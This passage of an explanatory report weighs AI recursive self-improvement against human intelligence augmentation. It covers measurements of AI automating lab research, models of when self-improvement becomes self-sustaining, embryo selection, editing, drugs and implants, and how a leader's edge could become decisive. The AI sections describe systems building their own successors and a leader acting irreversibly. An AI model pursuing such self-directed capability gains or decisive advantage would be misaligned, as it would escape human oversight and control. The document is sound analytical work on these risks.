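The 10% gain in these examples has to apply to the whole process that produces the next improvement. If a project with 1% of a field's researchers doubles its output, as in the earlier example, the whole field produces only 1% more. An early group of augmented researchers would remain a small share of their field for many years, while AI researchers could become a large share as fast as laboratories could run more of them.

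Progress in AI also has causes that AI research doesn't directly affect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates the growth in effective computing power into three factors. Each year, a given sum of money buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and software becomes about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about eleven a year, though each estimate is uncertain. If AI doubled the speed of software progress alone, software efficiency would rise about ninefold a year, and effective computing power about 34-fold. Reaching any given level of effective computing power would then take nearly a third less time, which is a big change but less than a doubling of overall speed.

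### Small loops that already work

AI systems already improve some parts of the technology they depend on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. As Genewein and colleagues mention, it has found faster ways to multiply matrices and has improved circuits for production chips. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, so such discoveries can help train later systems.

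The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to Yudkowsky's original idea of a seed AI. It is a programming agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps a collection of them to build on. But the language model underneath stays the same. Ord expects that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will find some improvements, but thinks it is very unlikely to take off unless the model improves too.

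The larger loop runs through the laboratories that train the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can show how capable these systems are, but not how much they speed up AI development. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research using the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly as high as the test can measure fifteen months later. A researcher still has to decide what is worth investigating, which CORE-Bench does not test.

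### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to estimate how much AI research the company's own AI, Claude, performs.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured how far AI had automated its model development. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude rated the task's level of automation.

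The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale for these levels, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5.

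A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4, so the rise from 1% doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much research as before. If many tasks were just short of that level in February, a fairly small improvement could have pushed them over it by August. The index also measures how much of the work is automated, not how much faster it gets done. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using an AI to judge work done by AI is risky.

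Speeding up one task can leave another holding up the project, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's limiting step is now people reviewing the code. Human judgement sets the same limit when a person and an AI work as one system.

Staff surveys also provide evidence, but they are not very reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of AI use in an Anthropic risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

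### A doubling of pace

AP (2026) reported on 5 November 2026 that METR had later found Anthropic to be developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is better evidence than the company's own index, because METR is an outside group that had access to internal information and estimated speed directly.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, but warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

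A doubling in pace also doesn't measure what AI contributed, because a laboratory can move faster by hiring people and buying computers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues from one system to the next. Progress can speed up without meeting that test if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of each step. Progress would then probably slow down once the laboratory stopped adding people and computers.

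Other evidence from early in the acceleration suggests that AI played a smaller role. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

The most careful attempt to find out comes from a group of economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They note that automating all AI research would not be enough to guarantee this, as Good had assumed, because each discovery might still be harder than the last. In the version of their model that they fit to data, three numbers multiplied together must be more than one:

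1. how fast software efficiency grows, relative to how fast research effort grows;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient.

They estimate the first number, λ divided by β in Jones's notation, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. A value of 1 would put *r* at the borderline between improvement fading and accelerating, if AI did all the research and had enough computing power for its experiments.

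The third number is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On this scale, doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points. The second number must then be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least about 15%.

Nobody has measured that increase directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Over roughly the same period, the speed-up from using AI that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey rose from about nothing to fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

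The true figure may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers in general found a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times. If the speed-up is twofold, each point has added only about 4%. Engineering is also only one part of research, and a laboratory can't run more experiments than its computers allow.

But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the first ten points added 5% each, the last six must have added about 16% each to produce a fourfold rise, which would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

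The threshold depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The estimate of a threefold gain each year covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research effort is still tripling, the first number is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but its growth could still lower the first number and raise the threshold.

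So the calculation doesn't support a confident answer either way, but it shows that a laboratory can get a great deal of help from AI without having started an intelligence explosion.

### What could slow the loop

Cunningham and colleagues consider a shortage of computing power the most obvious obstacle. AI researchers may need more computers to test their ideas, and some software improvements help only in larger training runs. In an extreme case, better methods would accumulate faster than laboratories could build computers large enough to use them. Revenue from new AI systems pays for more computers, which creates a second loop, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop.

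Another possibility is that AI is good at improving some parts of a system but not others. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on one process and half on another, and AI makes the first process a hundred times more efficient. The whole run then needs slightly more than half as much computing as before, so it is almost twice as efficient. A second hundredfold improvement to the same process would barely reduce the total further. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, as with a program's speed, and less where researchers have to train a large model to test an idea.

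A self-sustaining loop could also be narrow. An AI might become extremely good at the work that feeds the loop, such as improving algorithms, mathematics and software, but improve much less at tasks whose results are hard to check, where it would stay closer to ordinary people. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a learning method that made it broadly capable.

In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, while the forecasters said 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, because an AI could build its successor without help and still make progress no faster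 than a human team would.

Better data might not give a clear warning of an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme one may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out, and that outsiders depend on patchy information that companies choose to release. Ord gives a mathematical reason for this difficulty. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole course of the loop, so laboratories can't establish it from even accurate measurements over a limited period. He suggests requiring them to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

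## How far a person's intelligence can be raised, and how soon

A long generation time would matter less if one round of augmentation could greatly raise people's ability. The methods with the largest predicted effects have never been tried on people, so those predictions come from calculation. The measured effects of drugs and schooling are small. Companies already sell embryo selection, but the resulting children are too young for anyone to know how it will affect their ability.

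### Choosing among ten embryos

Couples who have IVF, in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, often end up with several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many places in the genome. If the couple implant the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one, the expected gain is

(expected best of *n*) × (genetic spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the score within families).

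The expected best of *n* is how far, on average, the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The genetic spread in IQ among siblings can be estimated from the spread in the population, which has an SD of 15 points and therefore a variance of 225. If the additive effects of genes account for half of that variance, half of the genetic part is among children of the same parents, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. The genetic variance among siblings is then a quarter of 225, or about 56, which makes the SD 7.5 points. Siblings' actual IQs vary more than this because of upbringing and chance, but neither can be predicted from an embryo's genes.

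Accuracy is the correlation, among siblings, between the score and the true genetic value. With ten embryos, a perfect score (an accuracy of 1) would give a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 table. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that the table comes from a simulation of ten million couples, and that the best and worst of ten siblings could be as much as 23 points apart.

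Real scores are much less accurate. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. If genes account for 50% of that variation, the score captures less than a tenth of the genetic variance. Its accuracy is the square root of that fraction, about 0.29, and the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points. Karavani and colleagues then paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each. The gain averaged about 3 points and ranged from 1 to 7 across couples. With five embryos, the number in a typical IVF cycle, the average fell to about 2.5.

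The gain grows with the square root of the variation a score explains, so a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain. Extra embryos help even less. Karavani and colleagues calculate that choosing from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. They use an approximation, but the exact values for a bell curve still give only 2.1 times.

### How good a score could get

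Estimates of the largest possible gain differ mainly because they assume different limits on how much of the variation in IQ a genetic score could explain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern, puts that share at a third or more, based on studies of whether unrelated people with more similar DNA also have more similar test results. That would allow a gain of about 9 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

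The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at 14%, which allows about 6 points. This figure comes from a large study of siblings, which is a better guide for choosing among embryos than a study of unrelated people. If parents with a certain gene version read more to their children, a study of unrelated people may attribute the effect of the reading to the child's genes. Siblings grow up in the same home, so comparing them largely removes this error.

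| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, the score tested by Karavani and colleagues | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 14%, the limit from the study of siblings | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 33%, Gwern's limit | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 50%, a perfect score under Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The sibling studies have also produced a result that nobody can explain well. In one analysis of British data, gene versions associated with higher IQ when the child had them tended to be associated with lower IQ when only the parents had them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, genes probably don't work in opposite directions in parents and children, and the result probably comes from an unknown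 source of error that would also distort the scores.

Sellers claim gains near the top of the range of independent estimates. *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post in favour of the technology, puts the gain from the company Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points. The online magazine Aporia reports that a score from another company, Herasight, predicts almost 90% as well within families as between them. A commenter there tried Herasight's calculator and got an estimated gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos.

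A gain of 7 points needs, by the formula, a score that explains about 18% of the variation in IQ, more than the supposed limit of 14%. The company's figure may be too high or the limit too low, though the dispute is over a few points either way. Short, unreliable intelligence tests miss some of the real differences between siblings, so a study with better tests might find a higher limit.

### What parents would get

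The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. But it may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the couple must then use the next best. Using the scores available in 2016 and data from two groups of IVF patients, Gwern estimated that such losses would cut the average gain to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other. Better scores would raise these figures in proportion, but couples with few eggs would still gain little.

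A higher average also guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues imagine a future score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ, used by average parents to choose among ten embryos. The child's expected IQ would be 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below the population average. Scores predict height far better, yet in most of the large families the team studied, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

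According to Gwern, the first baby from polygenic embryo screening was born in 2020. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* reports that the scores work best in people who resemble those in the original study, and such studies have drawn mostly on people of European descent. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and says most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, thinks governments and professional bodies should consider prohibiting it, partly because parents may treat a child as a product that failed to meet its specification.

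A small average gain has a larger effect at the top of the range. If a group's average IQ rises by 5 points and its spread stays the same, the share of people above 145 rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this. If 10% did, and each child gained 5 points, around 900 more such people would be born in the country each year, on top of about 4,900. That would usefully add to the supply of scientists, but it would hardly amount to a decisive lead.

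### More embryos, or more rounds

Laboratories could make hundreds of embryos if they could turn skin cells into eggs. Gwern thinks selection on this scale could in practice raise IQ by 15 to 30 points (1 to 2 SDs), but that depends on much better polygenic scores. The best of 500 embryos would score about 3 SDs above the average. Selecting it would add less than 7 points with the score from 2019, and about 12 with a score at the siblings' limit.

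Repeated selection could go much further. Adding up the gains from six rounds of choosing one embryo in ten gives about 20 points with the 2019 score, 37 at the siblings' limit and 69 with a perfect score. These totals are too high, because selection uses up some of the variation and scores lose accuracy as each round reshuffles the genes. Most scores rely on markers that are usually inherited with the variants that affect intelligence, and reshuffling separates the two.

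The difficulty is still making the eggs. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has produced a healthy human embryo this way. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and those had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would need a reliable way to make eggs in every round.

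Cloning doesn't require a polygenic score. If a donor's IQ is 6 SDs above average and genes account for 60% of the difference, the clone's expected IQ is 3.6 SDs above average, or 154. This is within Gwern's estimate of 3 to 4 SDs for the best donor in the world. A clone would gain far more than a child selected from ten embryos, but wouldn't be expected to surpass the donor. Many countries ban human cloning, and no one is known to have done it.

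### Editing genes

Editing would let a laboratory add a helpful gene version that neither parent has. Gwern, in *Embryo Editing*, sees two advantages over selection.

A laboratory can edit a single embryo without needing others to choose from, and if that embryo fails to implant, the laboratory can make the same edits to the next one. Gwern adds that a 2025 analysis by Peter Visscher and colleagues supersedes his early estimates. Their analysis concerns disease, and they predicted that editing many variants at once in embryos could become feasible within three decades.

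Raising intelligence would take many genetic edits, because each common variant seems to change IQ by a few tenths of a point at most. If each edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. That assumes every edit changes a variant that affects intelligence, but studies often identify only a nearby marker. A marker is good enough for selection, since children usually inherit it together with the variant that matters, but editing the marker would have no effect. If only one edit in three changed the right variant, the same gain would take 225 edits.

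In 2023, the company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 genetic edits each, intended to make their kidneys safer to transplant into people. The company edited cells in a dish, then cloned the pigs from them. Most of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one molecular guide could find many of them, but an embryo edited for intelligence would need dozens of different guides. Gwern lists the need for so many guides among the main obstacles, together with damage at unintended places in the genome.

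Even one edit can go badly wrong. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2020 that when they tried to repair a blindness-causing mutation in human embryos, many of the embryos lost the whole chromosome or a large part of it. Newer tools reduce this danger by changing single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, but the new variant may still have other effects. For example, the genetic tendency to do well on intelligence tests overlaps slightly with the tendency to autism, and nobody knows what changing a hundred such variants at once would do.

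The law is a further obstacle. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering applications involving edited embryos.

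### Drugs and schooling

Drugs could help people who are already adults, without the wait for children to grow up, but a 2020 set of meta-analyses by Carl Roberts and colleagues found only small benefits in healthy people. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about 0.21 SDs and modafinil by 0.12, which would be about 3 and 2 points on an IQ scale. Amphetamine had no clear overall effect. The tests mostly measured attention, memory and self-control, and the benefit wears off with the drug.

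The drugs may even make people worse at hard problems. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 people tried to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. On the drugs they worked harder but less effectively, and those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that the drugs would improve the work of the best researchers.

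Supplements have not done much better. *SRG 4* reported in 2014 that Gwern would not be surprised if creatine raised normal people's IQ by 3 points. A later trial with 123 participants estimated a gain of 1 to 2.5 points, but the result was also consistent with no gain.

Schooling has a clearer effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Some of the best evidence comes from countries that raised the school-leaving age, which made pupils stay on whether or not they were academically inclined. Studies of these changes found a gain of about 2 points a year. It is less clear whether schooling improves reasoning in general or only some of the skills that the tests measure. Someone who already has a doctorate also can't expect to gain 20 points from another ten years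 of study.

Public health has probably raised intelligence more than any drug has, mainly by preventing harm. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*. In the discussion below it, one reader estimated that American teenagers gained perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and early 1990s because they had less lead in their blood. Another put the gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 points. Such measures could help a great many people, but they wouldn't raise the intelligence of someone who already has enough iodine and no lead poisoning.

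### Implants

Current brain implants restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used one to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A group at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease could communicate at about 32 words a minute, with around 97% of the words right. Both are slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute.

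Cursor control is slower still when measured in bits. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second, which is close to what a healthy person manages with a mouse. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through the senses but act and make choices at only about ten, whether typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. They argue that the link between brain and computer is therefore not the main limit, which counts against Musk's case for a faster connection.

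A few implants have improved memory. In 2018, a team from Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California recorded patterns of activity in patients' brains when they remembered something correctly, then used electrodes to stimulate their brains with similar patterns. Performance on memory tests improved by about 35%. The patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. No published trial has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning, and the risks of surgery make such a trial hard to justify.

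### Uploads

By 2024, the largest brain researchers had mapped completely, neuron by neuron, was an adult fruit fly's. The FlyWire project traced about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Scientists have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole human brain would need more than a million times as much storage.

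A wiring diagram is only the first step towards emulating a brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model from the fly's wiring and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But they gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, and the model does not learn. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later no emulation reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change with experience.

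The largest brain map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of a human brain would not be finished until about 2107. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and better software for tracing neurons could shorten the wait considerably. But that software is itself AI, so a sudden acceleration in uploading would probably follow rapid progress in AI rather than precede it.

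### People working with AI

Working with AI is the only method that is both available now and improving quickly. The standard review of the older evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI usually made the result worse, apparently because people could not tell when to overrule it.

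Most of those systems were far weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date. But the pattern has appeared with language models too. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors diagnosing difficult cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors gained almost nothing from using the model, though training in how to use it might have helped.

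Tasks without a single right answer have shown larger gains. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

Programming is closer to the work that self-improvement would require. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By early 2026, METR estimated that developers from the same group took about 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty range included no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

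A person who achieves more with AI has not necessarily become more intelligent. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that access to GPT-4 improved marks on practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those pupils did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Pupils who lean on the AI need continued access to it. Since anyone else with access to the same commercial AI model gets the same help, an early user gains little lasting advantage, unlike someone with a rare combination of genes.

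### The calendar

A person selected as an embryo in 2027 would be born in 2028, leave school in about 2046 and, with a quick start, be doing original research around 2050. Someone who took the usual route through a doctorate would start a few years later. The dates in the table allow 22 years from birth to research. For repeated selection and editing, the dates also assume, for illustration, that the technology becomes safe and legal in the year given.

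| Method | Gain in IQ or performance | First researchers to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and schooling | Measured: a few points | Now |
| Work with AI | Measured: from nothing to large, depending on the task | Now |
| One round of embryo selection, from 2027 | Calculated: about 3 to 6 points from ten embryos, before IVF losses | About 2050 |
| Six rounds in the laboratory, from 2035 | Calculated: perhaps 20 to 40 points | About 2061 |
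| Editing 75 variants, from 2045 | Calculated: about 15 points | About 2068 |
| Implants | None shown in healthy people | Unknown |
| Uploads | None yet | Unknown |

Forecasts for AI that can do research vary widely, but most put it before 2050. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, when the selected child would be a baby. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, when the child would be 19. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement and could come sooner.

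These forecasts are not very reliable. The same survey's estimate was 2060 only a year earlier, and the experts METR questioned in 2025 mostly doubted that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. But even if automated research took until 2060, people selected as embryos in 2027 would have only about ten years of research to use their few extra points. The larger gains from repeated selection would arrive a year too late unless the laboratory technique was ready before 2035.

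## Whether an intellectual lead becomes a decisive one

To make an intellectual lead decisive, its holder has to turn it into money, computers or weapons before rivals catch up or join forces. Augmented people have the extra problem that there would be very few of them at first.

### Counting exceptional people

Suppose intelligence follows the bell curve all the way to its extremes. About one person in 31,600 is then at least 4 SDs above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 160, so a world of 8 billion people contains about 250,000 of them. Now suppose a programme takes 10,000 people at random and raises each by 1 SD. An IQ of 160 is then only 3 SDs above the group's average, so about 14 of them will reach it, joining the 250,000 already at that level. A very large gain has a quite different effect, even if fewer people receive it.

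| Level above the mean | World of 8 billion | 10,000 people raised by 1 SD | 1,000 people raised by 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SDs | 250,000 | 14 | 841 |
| 5 SDs | 2,300 | 0.3 | 500 |
| 6 SDs | 8 | 0.003 | 159 |
| 7 SDs | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 23 |

The fractions are expected numbers. We would expect one person at 7 SDs in about a hundred worlds as populous as ours, while the small group with the large gain would include 23.

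Small gains therefore add slowly to a group of highly able people that already exists. Doubling the number of people above 4 SDs with gains of 1 SD would require augmenting about 190 million people, nearly a year and a half of the world's births. Only a very large gain, such as 5 SDs, would produce minds of a kind that doesn't exist yet. That is 75 IQ points, far more than the 20 to 40 that six rounds of laboratory selection might add. With a gain of 40 points, a cohort of 10,000 would include about one person as able as the most able person alive today.

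Nobody knows whether the bell curve holds so far from its centre, and the world figures also depend heavily on where that centre is. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of ways augmentation might backfire, one reader put the number of people with an IQ above 145 at 11 million. Another replied that test makers set the average of 100 in rich, healthy countries, and suggested 90 as a rough figure for the whole world, where illness and poor schooling hold many people's scores down. With that average, only about a million people are above 145, and the number above 160 falls from 250,000 to about 12,000, which is still enough that fourteen more would make little difference.

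An organised group could matter more than you would expect from its size. The 250,000 people already at 4 SDs work in every occupation and country, and many never went to a good school. If one in a thousand of them works on AI, that is 250 people. If a programme produced 841 more and trained them all as AI researchers, they would outnumber those 250 by more than three to one.

### What very able children go on to do

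The psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known study of gifted children in 1921. He chose about 1,500 young Californians, most with IQs of at least 135, and his successors followed them into old age. Many did well in the professions, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman's team tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize for physics. This counts less against IQ tests than it seems to, because Nobel Prizes in science are so rare that a group of this size could expect none even if its members had a hundred times the usual chance.

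A later study selected children more stringently. In 1971, Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University began looking for 12- and 13-year-olds who did very well on the mathematics section of a university entrance exam. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) traced 1,650 who had been in the top 1% and were by then around fifty. About 4% had tenure at a major research university and about 2% were top executives at well-known companies. The group held 681 patents. In a separate group of 320 at the one-in-10,000 level, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2% of American adults.

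Among children who scored in the top 1%, those with the highest scores later earned more patents and more science doctorates than those who had only just qualified, with no obvious point at which extra ability stopped helping. This supports the idea that people slightly more able than anyone today would achieve slightly more than today's best. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. But eminent scientists also attract the best students and the most money, so not all of their extra output comes from greater ability.

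None of this is good evidence about power. A tenured professor may dominate a small subject and have no influence outside it. The children in these studies also tended to come from educated families, and some had special teaching, so they would probably have done well even with somewhat lower scores.

Measuring the ability of people who already have power is more useful. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) looked up the military test scores that Swedish chief executives had received as young men. The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, only about 1 SD above the mean. Many of the people who worked for such executives must have been cleverer. Institutions evidently give people power for other reasons too, such as ambition, seniority and the ability to lead.

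Founding a software company is one way around those institutions. Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, who both attended the centre for gifted children that grew out of Stanley's study, became powerful by founding companies in which a few programmers could serve millions of people. They had to be early as well as clever. A sceptical post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that Einstein was similarly lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had prepared the way for his. The need for such luck limits what one genius can do in an arbitrary year, but it would limit a group less if they arrived just when seed AI had become possible.

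### How long AI developers stay ahead

Intellectual leads among AI developers are easier to follow because outsiders can compare their products every few weeks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

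Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. If doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, that gap corresponds to a little more than a threefold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

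The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, considers a claim that the top model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%. He concludes that, if so, the market is no longer "winner-take-all". The percentages don't mean much, since the index has an arbitrary zero, but the dates also suggest that the lead has shrunk, which fits Hanson's view that innovations spread quickly. Rivals can hire a leader's staff, read its papers and train their own models on its model's answers.

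Some of the 17 changes may be noise. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, with an uncertainty range of 156 to 167, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 157, with a range of 154 to 165. The index also mostly covers released models. A company that kept its best model private and used it for research could have a long lead that outsiders would not see.

A developer's position also depends on its computing power. A rival that downloads a model four months behind the best, but has a tenth of the leader's computers, can run roughly a tenth as many copies of a model of the same size. However, the best open models that small users can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This makes it hard for anyone to keep a fixed level of ability to themselves, though it doesn't help a rival overtake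 a leader that is still improving.

All these leads come from a period when people did much of the research. They show that an ordinary lead in AI closes quickly. That may not be true of a lead held by an AI that does nearly all the work of building its successor, because the pace of research would change.

### What a few months are worth

The faster a leader is improving, the more ability a four-month lead represents. A developer four months ahead is 26% more capable than its rival if ability doubles every year, but ten times as capable if ability doubles ten times a year. Ord therefore thinks that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

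The rival's improvement would also accelerate once its own AI reached the same stage, so the gap would not necessarily keep widening. Whether the lead becomes decisive depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible while it lasts. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace.

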